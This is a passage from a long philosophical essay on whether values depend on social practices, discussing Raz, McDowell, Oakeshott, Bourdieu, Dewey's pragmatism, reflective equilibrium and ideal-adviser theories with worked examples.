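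Raz accepted that mountains are beautiful whether or not anyone has the concepts to appreciate them, and a Platonist could say the same about quartets. Raz replied, in effect, that mountains can be beautiful without anyone aiming at beauty, but nobody can write a good opera without some idea of what they are trying to do. This distinction is fair for opera but less convincing for mathematics. People also need concepts to produce an elegant proof, but many mathematicians believe the elegance existed before anyone found it.

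Once a value exists, it no longer depends on the practice that created it. The practices that produced Greek tragedy disappeared long ago, yet people can still learn from texts what made a tragedy good. The value also applies where people don't already accept it. In Raz's words, it "bears on everything, without restriction". A critic can ask whether the music in a film deepens the dialogue as it would in a good opera, even if the director has never seen one. Raz was therefore not a relativist. He also denied that the practice makes opera good. Lilies are suitable birthday presents partly because people think so, but they aren't beautiful because people think so. Practices can also create bad things, such as betrayal, which came from the same practices as friendship.

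To explain why opera is good, Raz pointed to the way it combines music, acting and words, and to its heightened portrayal of central human experiences. An opponent may ask why that explanation isn't already an abstract statement of the value. Raz answered that a specific value is a particular mixture of more general ones. A romantic comedy and a domestic drama may both be optimistic, generous and well plotted, and differ only in how they combine these qualities. He extended this point to criminal justice. A good adversarial system has features that would be faults in a prosecutorial one, yet each can be good as the kind of system it is. An account of a good criminal court that covered both would have to leave those features out, and would give a judge in either system little help.

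The argument is strong for opera and courts, but Raz did not apply it to every value. He exempted simple sensory pleasure, the beauty of nature, the value of persons, and many values that are good because they make other valuable things possible. Freedom is one of these, since people can be free without anyone realising it. Justice is another when it means only that nobody treats a person unjustly, although it is also part of some relationships that depend on practices.

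Raz made a weaker claim about freedom, justice and the value of persons, which is that their point depends on practices. In his view, freedom matters because it allows people to pursue things like friendships and careers. Being a teacher can help give meaning to a life in a way that merely not being a murderer can't. He may well be right, but people can still say what freedom is without mentioning teaching or any other career.

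### Words that outsiders misapply

Values that Raz exempted might still depend on a shared way of life through the concepts people use to recognise them. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), observed that the facts determine whether thick concepts such as "coward" and "brutality" apply, and that these concepts also give people reasons to act. Whether a man is a coward depends on what he did, and people who have learned the word often agree at once about a new case. One explanation is that the word joins a neutral description to a verdict, so "coward" means something like "person who avoids danger, and shame on him". If so, someone who cared nothing for courage could learn only the description and still pick out all the same people.

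McDowell argued in 1981 that nobody could do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reconstructs his argument, known as the disentangling argument, in three steps:

- If a thick concept consists of an evaluation and a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases, then an outsider could learn which cases it covers without understanding the evaluation.
- No outsider could do that.
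- Therefore, nobody can split the concept into these two parts.

The encyclopedia's example is the word "lewd". An outsider who can't imagine the sexual morality behind the word may learn that it applies to open displays of sexuality, but they will have trouble predicting whether it applies to a nude statue, a medical lecture or a joke at a wedding. Like Wittgenstein's pupil at 1000, they have examples that fit several ways of continuing. Williams thought that how people apply the word to new cases depends on their interest in having it.

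He added that an observer need only imagine that interest, not share it. An anthropologist could learn to predict what people will call lewd while thinking their morality absurd. The disentangling argument therefore gives little support to the view that only members of a community can tell what its values require. It also supports the dependence claim less than it may appear to, because the anthropologist has to grasp a community's outlook, and that outlook needn't belong to any one practice. People use "cruel" in kitchens, prisons and nurseries, for example, so understanding the word doesn't tie the anthropologist to one of them.

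Separabilists, who think people can divide thick concepts into evaluation and description, have a good reply. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, agree that an outsider with only a neutral description would fail, but say this is because the meaning of a thick word contains ordinary evaluations such as "good". On their analysis, a courageous act is a good act in which someone accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm, and any act with that feature is good because of it. Nobody can apply this analysis without a view about which goods are worth the danger, yet it contains only descriptions and the thin words "good" and "evil". Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, likewise concludes that McDowell's argument assumes too much about what its targets are committed to. Those targets are non-cognitivists, who hold that moral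 judgements mainly express attitudes rather than beliefs.

If Elstein and Hurka are right about courage, the dependence claim is false for courage, because their analysis doesn't mention soldiering or any other practice. But a soldier and a whistleblower could both accept the analysis and still not know whether a bridge is worth risking a life for, or a disclosure worth risking a career. People plausibly learn to judge this from practices, which would support the loss claim instead.

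Williams thought that abstraction could do more damage than this. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members apply their thick concepts carefully but never ask whether they should use them. They may know a great deal about who is brave or shameful in their sense of the words. If they start to ask in general terms whether it is right to judge people this way, they may give up the concepts and lose the knowledge that went with them. This is why he said that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge". However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they might keep the concepts and just stop caring about them, as an atheist can still tell what counts as blasphemy.

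### What practitioners know

In "Rationalism in Politics" (1947), the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott argued that every skilled activity involves two sorts of knowledge, technical and practical. Technical knowledge consists of rules that people can write down, as in a cookery book. Practical knowledge exists only in use, and an apprentice acquires it by spending time with someone who constantly exercises it. Oakeshott's "rationalist" mistakenly thinks that all knowledge is technical. In "Political Education" (1951), Oakeshott added that cooking can't start from a cookery book, because someone who could already cook had to write it, and a reader who knows nothing about cooking can't use it.

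Oakeshott thought that political principles, like cookery books, summarise what people already know how to do. Readers in America and France took John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* for a set of abstract principles to put into effect, but Oakeshott thought Locke had summarised how the English were already used to running their affairs. The example is awkward for his view because the Americans used the summary to considerable effect. He could answer that the colonists had brought English habits with them and so knew how to read it. That answer is plausible for Massachusetts but less so for France, where readers had not inherited those habits.

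MacIntyre's definition of a practice doesn't include Oakeshott's claim that part of what practitioners know cannot be written down. Oakeshott's claim also covers more activities, because it applies whether or not an activity has internal goods, and so to planting turnips as much as to farming.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a more detailed account of how people acquire such knowledge. In *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1972), he drew on his fieldwork among the Kabyle, a Berber people of Algeria. He argued that summing up their gift exchange in the rule that every gift calls for a return leaves out the timing. Someone who gives back the same thing at once in effect refuses the gift, while someone who waits too long seems ungrateful. The delay also lets both sides treat each gift as generosity rather than repayment. People judge the delay well because of what Bourdieu called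 their habitus, the lasting dispositions that their upbringing has built into their tastes and even their posture.

Unlike MacIntyre, Bourdieu thought that these dispositions vary systematically with social class and help to keep the classes in place. In *Distinction* (1979), he used surveys of French taste to argue that people's preferences in music and art follow their education and class background, and that people mark their rank by what they admire. MacIntyre separated the love of music from the pursuit of status, but Bourdieu suspected that even a sincere love of music is one way people pursue status. If he was right, practitioners are unreliable witnesses to what their own practice is about, which counts against the insider claim. Internal goods could still be real, since a professor's daughter may owe her taste for Bartók to her parents and still hear what is good in his quartets.

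### Whether practitioners share one thing

Oakeshott and Bourdieu both supposed that training gives practitioners something in common that they can't fully state. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), the American social theorist Stephen Turner objected that nobody has shown how this could be the same thing in different people. Suppose two apprentices learn from the same cook. They watch the cook make different meals, make different mistakes and receive different corrections, yet both learn to make a good sauce. A theorist who says they have both acquired "the practice" has inferred a single hidden cause from similar results, but similar results can have different causes. The apprentices only had access to what the cook did, not to what was in the cook's head, so it is hard to explain how each could have received an exact copy of it. Turner concluded that there are only individual habits,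 which experience and correction make similar enough for people to work together.

Turner's objection is serious for anyone who treats a practice as something hidden in people that explains what they do. It is less serious for Rawls, whose rules are public, or for Raz, who required only that people behave in roughly the right way because they think it worthwhile. It is a bigger problem for MacIntyre, who needs the players in a chess game to recognise the same goods in it. Anyone can inspect their moves, but the moves don't prove that the players share this recognition, since one may love the fight and another the beauty of the endgame.

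The American philosopher of science Joseph Rouse defended practice theory by giving up the claim that participants share a hidden possession. In *How Scientific Practices Matter* (2002) and later essays, he argued that what people do belongs to one practice because they respond to one another and hold one another to account. For example, a chemist reports a result, and a second chemist fails to reproduce it. A third blames impure reagents, and all three argue about what a fair test would be. Their habits and their ideas of what the experiment was for may differ, but each has to answer to the others.

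Turner could say that correcting other people is just another individual habit. That may be right as a claim about causes. But Rouse doesn't need a common cause, just as two chess players don't need the same habits of thought to play the same game. Rouse's reply creates a greater difficulty for the dependence claim. In his view, what counts as doing chemistry well is part of what chemists are arguing about, and no participant's present opinion settles it. Anyone who defined good chemistry by referring to the practice would therefore be referring to an unfinished argument, which might support a different standard from the one chemists accept today.

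## The pragmatist view of values as results of practical inquiry

If chemists are still arguing about what good chemistry is, as Rouse thought, they need a way to settle it. John Dewey (1859–1952) had already proposed one for values of every kind. He thought people should act on their ideas about what is worth having, see whether they value the results, and revise the ideas if they don't. This approach belongs to pragmatism, a mainly American school of philosophy that judges ideas by what follows from acting on them. Dewey developed it in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939). He thought philosophers would do more good by looking for a method of improving value judgements than by seeking a supreme moral principle, so he did not offer one.

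### Prizing and appraising

Dewey noticed that "to value" can mean either to prize or to appraise. To prize something is to like it or hold it dear, which includes a tendency to go after it. A baby who turns towards a voice is prizing it without any idea of doing so. To appraise something is to ask whether it is worth prizing, given what it takes to get it and what it leads to.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Elizabeth Anderson uses ice cream to illustrate the difference between prizing and appraising. A child who sees a cone and shouts "goody!" is prizing it. An adult who says "I like ice cream" is reporting that they prize it, which is still not a value judgement. Suppose the adult then finds that ice cream gives them a stomach ache. They might give it up, take pills, or try a lactose-free brand, and they have to work out what each would be like.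 If they find that the lactose-free kind tastes just as good and the pills are a nuisance, this appraisal will change what they prize, and they will start to want the lactose-free kind.

On this account, a value judgement is a kind of prediction that if someone acted in a certain way, certain consequences would follow and the person would value them. Either part can be false, since the lactose-free brand may still cause a stomach ache, or may taste bad. Dewey agreed that people often like things that are bad for them, and treated liking only as evidence that something is good. The evidence is better when the person has considered more of the consequences, but further experience can always overturn it.

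### Getting fit

Dewey called an outcome an end-in-view when someone foresees it and uses it to guide what they are doing now. In *Human Nature and Conduct* he pointed out that people threw and shot things before they had anything to aim at, and set up targets later to make shooting more interesting. Similarly, a sailor steering for a harbour uses it to decide how to sail today, and reaching it will start another activity. Dewey also distinguished ends-in-view from wishes. People had long dreamed of flying, but flight became an aim only when they studied how a bird stays up although it is heavier than air, and began to look for ways to do the same.

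Suppose Ruth, an office worker, gets out of breath on the stairs. She dislikes this, and she envies a colleague who runs marathons. So far she has some prizings and a wish. She then works out that she has three free evenings a week, finds a running club near her home, and decides that being fit will mean running ten kilometres in under an hour by the autumn. The value is formed at this point, in the sense that she can now use her idea of being fit to decide what to do on a particular evening.

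She tests it by running. After two months she sleeps better and climbs stairs easily, so her prediction that she would like being fit was partly right. But she has also missed many dinners with her children, which she hadn't thought about when she chose her target. Then she tears cartilage in her knee. A physiotherapist tells her she could probably still run the race with strapping and painkillers, but would risk having trouble walking at sixty.

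When Ruth sees what she would have to put up with to run the ten kilometres, she asks what she wanted from them. She realises that she cared about having energy and being able to climb things, and that she had cared about the time mainly because everyone at the club did. She decides that being fit means being able to walk in the hills all day without pain, and still being able to do it in twenty years. Her value has changed because of what she learned about the means. Had her end been fixed, she would only have had to decide how to reach it, and the strapping might have been the answer. She then tests the new value. Swimming strengthens her leg but bores her, so she takes up cycling with a friend and finds that the company is a large part of what she enjoys, which again changes her idea of what she is exercising for.

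Dewey thought that people go wrong when they refuse to make such revisions. An end then becomes "frozen and isolated", which he thought could happen to health as easily as to honesty, and could lead to narrowness and even fanaticism. He compared someone who sees only the consequence they want to a person who holds a finger close to one eye and concludes that it is bigger than the mountain behind it. In *Theory of Valuation* he used a comic story by the English essayist Charles Lamb, in which a house burns down with pigs inside and the owners discover how good roast pork tastes. From then on, they build houses, put pigs in them and burn them down. Their enjoyment of the pork is reasonable, but they value it without considering the houses they destroy to get it.

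One could reply that Ruth's value never changed. Perhaps "fit" always meant having a body that lets her do what she cares about, and she only learned from the injury what that requires. This resembles the argument that helpfulness is the same in every classroom and that facts about exams only affect how to apply it. Dewey could accept that the general phrase is true of Ruth at every stage. But she could have recited it on her first evening at the club and still strapped up her knee in the autumn, so it didn't guide her until she had worked out what it meant for her. This is a good reply, but it doesn't quite settle the matter, because a phrase too vague to guide a decision might still state what makes the decision right.

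Ruth might be consoling herself about running, like the fox in Aesop's fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Dewey needs to distinguish learning from consolation, and one way is to ask what Ruth would do if her knee healed completely. If she would go back to chasing the hour, the injury changed only what she could get. If she would keep cycling with her friend, she has probably learned something about what is worth wanting.

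### General values as tools

Dewey still accepted general values. In *Theory of Valuation* he described how doctors use the idea of health. The idea came from many cases in which doctors found out what was wrong with someone and what helped, rather than from a definition of perfect health against which they measured each patient. A doctor applies the idea to the next patient and may find that it needs correcting.

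In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey also called moral principles "hypotheses with which to experiment". People have been experimenting with conduct for a very long time, and he thought it the height of foolishness to lightly disregard the principles that have held up. But a principle that worked well may do harm when conditions change. Dewey remarked that people call it quackery to offer a ready-made rule for every illness, yet moralists have made it their chief ambition to offer such rules for conduct.

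McDowell and Dancy mostly treat the novelty of situations as a reason to doubt that principles can capture good judgement. Dewey concluded almost the opposite, that people need principles in unfamiliar situations to direct their attention to how the case resembles earlier ones and how it differs. He thought someone who only repeats a habit doesn't need a principle, because they don't have to think. Dewey also found a use for the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's test of asking whether everyone could act on the same motive. He thought Kant was wrong to believe that the test left consequences out, but he recommended making a habit of it because people who want something badly tend to exaggerate what favours it and to plead "just this once".

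Aristotle's equitable judge corrects the law only for the case at hand. Dewey wanted the correction to change the rule itself, so that the next judge would start with a better one. He accepted something close to the no-rule claim, since he thought no set of principles would ever be final. But he had more hope for principles than McDowell did, because he thought people could keep improving them.

### What practitioners may not settle for themselves

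Dewey, like MacIntyre, thought that people find out what is good by taking part in activities, and that some activities are worth doing for their own sake. In the chapter on educational values in *Democracy and Education* (1916), he held that pupils should at some time enjoy arithmetic, as well as poetry, as a good in itself, and that a pupil who never enjoys arithmetic this way will later miss some of its usefulness. A reader of MacIntyre could call this enjoyment an internal good.

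MacIntyre and Dewey differ over what can count against the standards of a practice. MacIntyre expected a beginner to accept the standards first and understand them later. Dewey would have told Ruth to respect the running club's standards, since they sum up what many runners have learned, but to treat them as provisional. For Dewey, her knee and her children's dinners are both evidence about how much a fast time is worth, although neither has anything to do with excellence in running. MacIntyre thought that a person has to fit several practices into one life, and he might have advised Ruth to run less, but this would not change the runners' idea of good running. Dewey would treat the problems caused by living by a standard as a reason to revise the standard itself.

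Dewey was also more suspicious of custom. People may avoid a food because a disaster once happened after someone ate it, and keep avoiding it long after everyone has forgotten why. Practitioners grow attached to such habits and come to think they are right. This gives Dewey a reason to doubt the insider claim, which he could otherwise have found attractive. He admired connoisseurs, but Anderson explains that a connoisseur in his sense can state their reasons for liking something and has enough experience to be confident that no further discovery would spoil the liking. A beginner can listen to those reasons and try the thing for themselves.

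Dewey's position on the dependence claim is harder to determine. *Value as Practice and the Practice of Value* reads him as holding that values are concrete practices, which people acquire by interacting with their surroundings, and that inquiry begins when an established practice can't deal with a new problem. If this is right, Dewey denied that any values exist outside practice. But he also thought that some problems recur in many situations, so a general value can be useful in all of them. Such a value depends on people having had practical problems, but it need not refer to medicine, running or any other particular practice. This dependence is much weaker than the kind MacIntyre claimed for the goods of chess.

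### How researchers and designers have used the idea

This question matters in practice to technology designers, many of whom now want their products to respect values such as privacy. In *Values as hypotheses*, JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves (2015) describe a common approach in which designers first try to understand a value better and then apply it. They reject this approach and, following Dewey, treat a value as a hypothesis until a designer has acted on it and seen the results. One reason they give is that the same value can be worth serving in one design and not in another. In the University of Washington's *Values as Hypotheses*, JafariNaimi suggests that designers ask which situation requires action and what action it requires.

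Suppose a hospital wants to monitor heart patients at home with a wearable sensor and tells its designers to protect privacy. Designers would usually look up what privacy means or survey some patients, write a requirement such as "only doctors may see the readings", and build the device. A designer who followed JafariNaimi and colleagues would treat that requirement as a guess and let a few patients live with an early, rough version. One patient might want her daughter to see the readings, so that the daughter stops phoning every evening to check on her. But the readings also show when the patient leaves the house, which she would rather keep to herself. The designer would then revise the sensor and the idea of privacy together.

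A trial like this is harder to interpret than the word "hypothesis" suggests. If the patients dislike the sensor, the fault may be in the value, in the designer's interpretation of it, or in the software. Doctors face the same difficulty when a treatment fails, because the diagnosis may have been wrong. A successful design does not confirm a value either. If a few patients are happy for a month, the designer has learned something useful, that this version of privacy suits them, but has learned little about whether it would suit anyone else.

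Boenink and Kudina (2020), in *Values in responsible research and innovation*, apply Dewey's ideas to a field that tries to align new technology with society's values while the technology is still being developed. They reviewed the articles in the field's journal up to the end of 2018 and found hardly any discussion of what values are. One of the two leading approaches takes its values from the treaties and charters of the European Union, and the other asks the people a technology will affect. Boenink and Kudina think both risk an "entity trap", treating values as ready-made things that a researcher only has to collect. They partly blame grammar, because nouns like "autonomy" sound like names of objects, though they admit they need such nouns too.

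Pragmatists recommend studying valuing, an activity people often do without noticing. Someone who drives to work does so out of habit, which may have begun because there was no bus, and doesn't decide every morning that comfort matters more than sustainability. If a researcher asked this person to list their values, they might well put sustainability near the top. Even a value that everyone accepts needs interpretation. Doctors generally aim to respect their patients' autonomy, and many countries require this by law, but a doctor still has to work out how to respect the autonomy of a man who has come in with a minor complaint for the third week running.

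In the hospital, a researcher who followed Boenink and Kudina would start before there was anything to try out. They would watch how patients and nurses handle information now, and ask what privacy means in that clinic compared with elsewhere. They would also ask what problem the present routines were meant to solve, which patients they suit, and how they came about. Then they would try to imagine what the sensor would disrupt. They would put little trust in a survey in which patients rank privacy against safety, because two patients who both choose privacy may mean different things by it. If privacy and safety seemed to conflict, they would consider whether people could reinterpret one of them before considering a trade-off.

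JafariNaimi and colleagues would therefore have the researcher learn mainly from making things, while Boenink and Kudina rely more on observation and history. The second method suits a technology that would be dangerous or expensive to try out, but Boenink and Kudina acknowledge that it is slow, usually covers only a few cases, and gives politicians little to generalise from. It also gives researchers more say than the patients may want them to have, because the researchers interpret what the patients do. For these reasons they offer it as an addition to existing approaches. They think a list of basic values works better when a technology is supposed to correct something most people already consider wrong.

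Their example of a successful combination, the 2018 European framework for artificial intelligence AI4People, isn't very convincing. Four of its five principles came from medical ethics, and twelve experts advised on it. AI4People did examine the opportunities and risks of using AI, and it added a fifth principle, explicability, because people often can't tell how AI systems work. But this is very different from spending time in a clinic to find out what the staff mean by privacy.

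Boenink and Kudina leave open whether their approach can justify any values or avoid relativism. The hospital could use it to learn what its patients care about without learning whether they are right to care about those things. Dewey hoped for more, since he believed people could learn through inquiry that some of their values were mistaken.

### Whether an end has to be fixed somewhere

Ruth counted cycling as a success because it gave her energy and didn't hurt, but she never tested whether pain was bad. The standard objection to Dewey generalises from cases like this. Every test needs a standard for passing it. If that standard is supported by another test, that test needs a standard too, and the series has to stop at something nobody has tested. If it stops at a highest good, Dewey was wrong to say that there are no fixed ends. If it stops at whatever a person happens to want, his theory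 becomes the view, usually attributed to David Hume, that desires supply the ends and reason only finds the means.

In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey discussed a version of this objection based on measurement. On this version, people can compare lengths because they have a foot-rule, so they must have a fixed measure of value to choose rationally between rival goods. Dewey answered that no foot-rule is fixed in itself, since it expands in the heat, and that people devised it by comparing things, to make later comparisons easier. The history of measurement since then supports him. In 1960 an international conference replaced the definition of the metre based on a metal bar kept near Paris with one based on a wavelength of light, and in 1983 it changed the definition again. But his critics can use this example too, because the scientists relied on other standards to revise this one, preferring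 the new definitions for being more stable and easier to reproduce.

Anderson restates Dewey's reply in a way that allows for this. She grants that every inquiry takes something for granted, and quotes Dewey's admission that judgement eventually meets "the brute act of holding something dear as its limit". But whatever a person holds dear on one occasion, they may appraise on another, perhaps because of what happened when they acted on it. She imagines someone walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow, and the walker has poor balance, so the lake begins to look less attractive. Here the walker takes the fear of injury as fixed and reconsiders the goal. A year later the same walker might decide that they have been too timid all their life, and reconsider the fear instead.

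This answers the argument for a highest good. Every inquiry needs some standard, but it doesn't follow that all inquiries share one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother.

The comparison with Hume is more difficult. Anderson argues that people decide how much weight to give their concerns while they are choosing, so their existing desires can't settle the choice in advance. Her example, taken from Dewey, is a man who usually buys cheap, durable suits but now needs one for job interviews, so he may decide that style matters more than price. A follower of Hume would say that he wanted a good job all along and that the new weights follow from this desire. That seems to explain the man's choice well. It works less well for Ruth, who didn't know she wanted company on her rides until she had it. The follower of Hume might say that she always had a disposition to enjoy company.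 But if dispositions that nobody has noticed count as ends, then people can't list their ends before they act, which is most of what Dewey wanted to show.

Dewey still has to explain why a revised value is better, and not merely different. Ruth has failed by her first standard, since she will never run the ten kilometres in an hour. She has succeeded by her second, but that doesn't show the second is better, because the judgment already assumes it. Dewey's best answer is that the second standard takes more of the consequences into account. When Ruth chose the first, she didn't know what it would do to her knee, and she would have thought this important if she had known. This is a good reason to call the change an improvement, at least when the earlier self would have accepted the new evidence as relevant.

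The pragmatist view doesn't explain whose consequences count. Dewey insisted that people consider consequences impartially, and called it wilful folly to let one attractive result hide all the others. His image of a finger hiding a mountain fits a factory owner who has never thought about where the fumes go, but not one who knows exactly what they do to the neighbours and doesn't mind. According to Anderson, Dewey thought that the good is what people with foresight and wide sympathies desire. Any inquiry needs foresight, but many inquiries, such as how to run a profitable factory, go well without wide sympathies. Dewey also wrote in *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920) that growth is "the only moral 'end'", so he seems to have had a fixed end of his own.

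He could answer that sympathy has itself stood up to experience, and Anderson has elsewhere treated the abolition of slavery as a case of people learning that a practice was wrong. Dewey also thought that the demands people make on one another are a separate source of evidence about what to do, which no one can reduce to their own desires. If the neighbours can sue the factory or stop working there, the fumes become a problem for the owner too, who will have to inquire into what to do about them. If they have no such power, an owner who doesn't care about them can go on inquiring successfully into how to make more money.

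## The opposing view that reflection can draw out our values

Someone might still change the factory owner's mind by asking how the owner would feel if another factory did the same to them. If the question works, it is because the owner already objects to people being poisoned for someone else's profit, but has applied that objection only to themselves. Many philosophers think people can learn a good deal about their own values by working out what follows from what they already believe.

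People also seem able to carry a value from one practice to another. A football referee who becomes a magistrate has a lot to learn about evidence and sentencing, but she doesn't have to learn impartiality again. She knows that she shouldn't favour the side she likes or give in to whoever shouts, and she can tell a colleague this without mentioning football. McDowell might say that she has brought a trained eye with her and that the words are only a reminder of it, but a colleague who has never watched a match can still learn something from them.

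### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described a procedure for this kind of reflection in 1955, when he asked what justifies the rules of logic. He thought people amend a rule if it permits an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they aren't willing to amend. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls applied the same procedure to moral principles, and used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which principles and judgements agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that he wanted people to start from considered judgements, which they make when they know the relevant facts, aren't frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain from the answer.

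Suppose a history teacher wants her exams to be fair, and starts with the principle that every student should sit them under the same conditions. One of her students is blind. The principle would require giving him the same printed paper, and she is sure that would be unfair. She has to give up either the principle or the judgement, and she is much more confident of the judgement. She asks herself what is wrong with giving him the printed paper, and decides that it would test his eyesight when she is trying to test his knowledge of history. Her revised principle is that nobody's mark should depend on something the examiner isn't trying to test.

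She then tests the revised principle on cases she hadn't considered when she framed it. A dyslexic student asks to use a spellchecker. The principle supports this in a history exam but not in a spelling test, which seems right to her. She has also always taken marks off for bad handwriting, which the principle counts against. This time she is surer of the principle than of her old judgement, so she stops. Her principle and judgements now agree, though another case could change that.

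The revised principle also works outside schools. Many orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that the panel can't see the players, and someone who had learned about fairness only from history exams could explain why. The dependence claim therefore looks false for this kind of fairness. But to apply the principle, people have to know what the examiner should be trying to test, which may require knowing the practice. Whether a violinist's stage presence should count, for example, is a question about orchestral playing. The insider claim could still be true of questions like this.

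The teacher has reached only a narrow reflective equilibrium, because she has fitted a principle to judgements she mostly already held. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares this to writing a grammar. A set of principles can describe someone's moral sensibility just as a grammar can describe a speaker's command of syntax, and it could do so even for a bigot whose opinions are consistent.

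To reach a wide reflective equilibrium, the teacher would also have to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories about people and society. She might ask whether exams should reward effort, or read psychologists on whether extra time helps every student or only some. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this. The American philosopher Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version from 1979, added that the background theories need some independent support. If the teacher's only reason for believing that exams exist to certify knowledge is her judgement about the blind student, that belief gives her principle no extra support.

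The wide version is better at justifying principles, but it's less clear that it draws out values the teacher already had. Its defenders allow that she might read Marx or Nietzsche and end up with a completely different outlook. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, present a formal model that helps to show what is at stake. In simplified form, it gives each combination of principles and judgements a score:

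score = (a × account) + (s × systematicity) + (f × faithfulness)

"Account" measures how well the principles cover the judgements, "systematicity" how much follows from a few principles, and "faithfulness" how close the judgements are to the ones the person started with. Their weights, a, s and f, add up to one. If f is large, the result will be close to a description of the person's original values, but if f is small, it may be a neat set of principles that the person has only just acquired.

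People may also reflect carefully and end up without principles. The index to Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* defines reflective equilibrium as a state in which judgements "at all levels of generality" agree. Someone could reach that state with only judgements about particular cases, as McDowell's good person might. Reflection can therefore bring out principles where people's judgements have a pattern, but it does not guarantee that they do.

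### Asking a better-informed self

Some of the teacher's judgements may rest on ignorance, and she can't correct mistakes she can't notice. Ideal adviser accounts deal with this by defining a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton imagines a traveller called Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in working out how to achieve his ends. If Lonnie-Plus were about to take Lonnie's place, he would want to want clear fluids, even though he knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find them.

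Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie because the two need different things. For example, Lonnie needs more information, but Lonnie-Plus does not. The philosopher Michael Smith made a similar point with a story about a squash player, which Tubert (2016) retells in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*. The player has just suffered a humiliating defeat. If she were perfectly rational, she would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But she is so angry that she would hit the winner in the face with her racquet if she got that close, so a rational adviser would want her to leave the court and calm down.

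On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because of his adviser's wishes. The same facts explain why the adviser, Lonnie-Plus, would recommend them. People can state these facts without mentioning any shared practice, so the case supports the view that values can be extracted from practices. But it is an easy case, because people can benefit from water without any training.

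In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith also required an ideal person's desires to be general in form and to belong to a coherent, unified set. He hoped that all such people would end up with the same basic desires, which would make morality objective. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith concludes that his argument for this failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each think carefully about the other's premises. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks morality rests on principles that people can justify to one another. To decide which of them started from credible premises, Smith would already have to know what is desirable, which the argument was meant to establish.

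Smith failed to show that reflective people would agree, and he now argues from the nature of agency instead. His failure is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to prove a value correct by reflection, but much less serious for anyone who only wants to draw values out, since Singer and Scanlon have both stated theirs.

### Whether one adviser could know every life

Lonnie-Plus mainly has to know about digestion, but an adviser to someone choosing between a life in chess and a life in music has to know what is good about each. MacIntyre thought people could recognise such goods only by taking part in the activity. The American philosophers David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that no single adviser could combine the experience of very different lives.

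In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) contrasts choosing a life with choosing an ice cream. Someone can try liquorice and peach and then pick one, because eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change their tastes. But someone choosing between a life spent caring about other people's feelings and one of "resolute obtuseness" is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no character of their own, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other.

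Sobel considered two ways an adviser might gather the experience. The adviser could live each life in turn and remember them all, but someone who remembers playing in the great concert halls can't find out what it is like to spend a whole life on a small island and never think about leaving. Or the adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. They would then remember many verdicts, reached while caring about quite different things, and would still need a way to decide between them.

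Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument and replies that the argument assumes an adviser who never makes a mistake. People make rough comparisons between lives all the time, and an adviser who did this rather better would still be worth listening to. A commenter on the same page suggests accepting that some lives are incomparable. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some the other, perhaps neither is better for that person. Norlin proposes a more modest adviser, who knows everything the person could know and nothing more.

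None of these replies offers a ranking of every life a person might lead, and Sobel and Rosati seem to have been right that hoping for one was too ambitious. But people rarely need such a ranking. A cellist wondering whether to take a job in another city can imagine being better informed about the job, the city and her own habits without knowing what it is like to be obtuse.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser's own wants differ from the person's, so the adviser needs a standard for turning them into advice, which more knowledge wouldn't provide. An adviser who has learned to love fine wine shouldn't recommend it to someone who wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the account was supposed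 to explain. If Shemmer is right, people can use an imaginary adviser to correct their mistakes about the facts, but they need some idea of a good life before they start.

### Saying what people already do

The American philosopher Robert Brandom defended a way of drawing out norms that starts from practice. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he accepted Wittgenstein's regress argument that if applying a rule always required another rule, people could never apply any. He concluded that stated rules depend on norms already implicit in what people do. Before anyone states a rule, people treat some of one another's actions as correct and others as mistakes.

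In a village where nobody has ever stated a rule about borrowing, people might still scold anyone who keeps a borrowed tool, and then stop lending to that person. For Brandom, these reactions amount to a norm, because the villagers are treating the borrower as committed to returning the tool. Once they have words like "if" and "ought", they can also say that if you borrow something, you ought to return it. Brandom thought the main use of such words was to state inferences people were already making.

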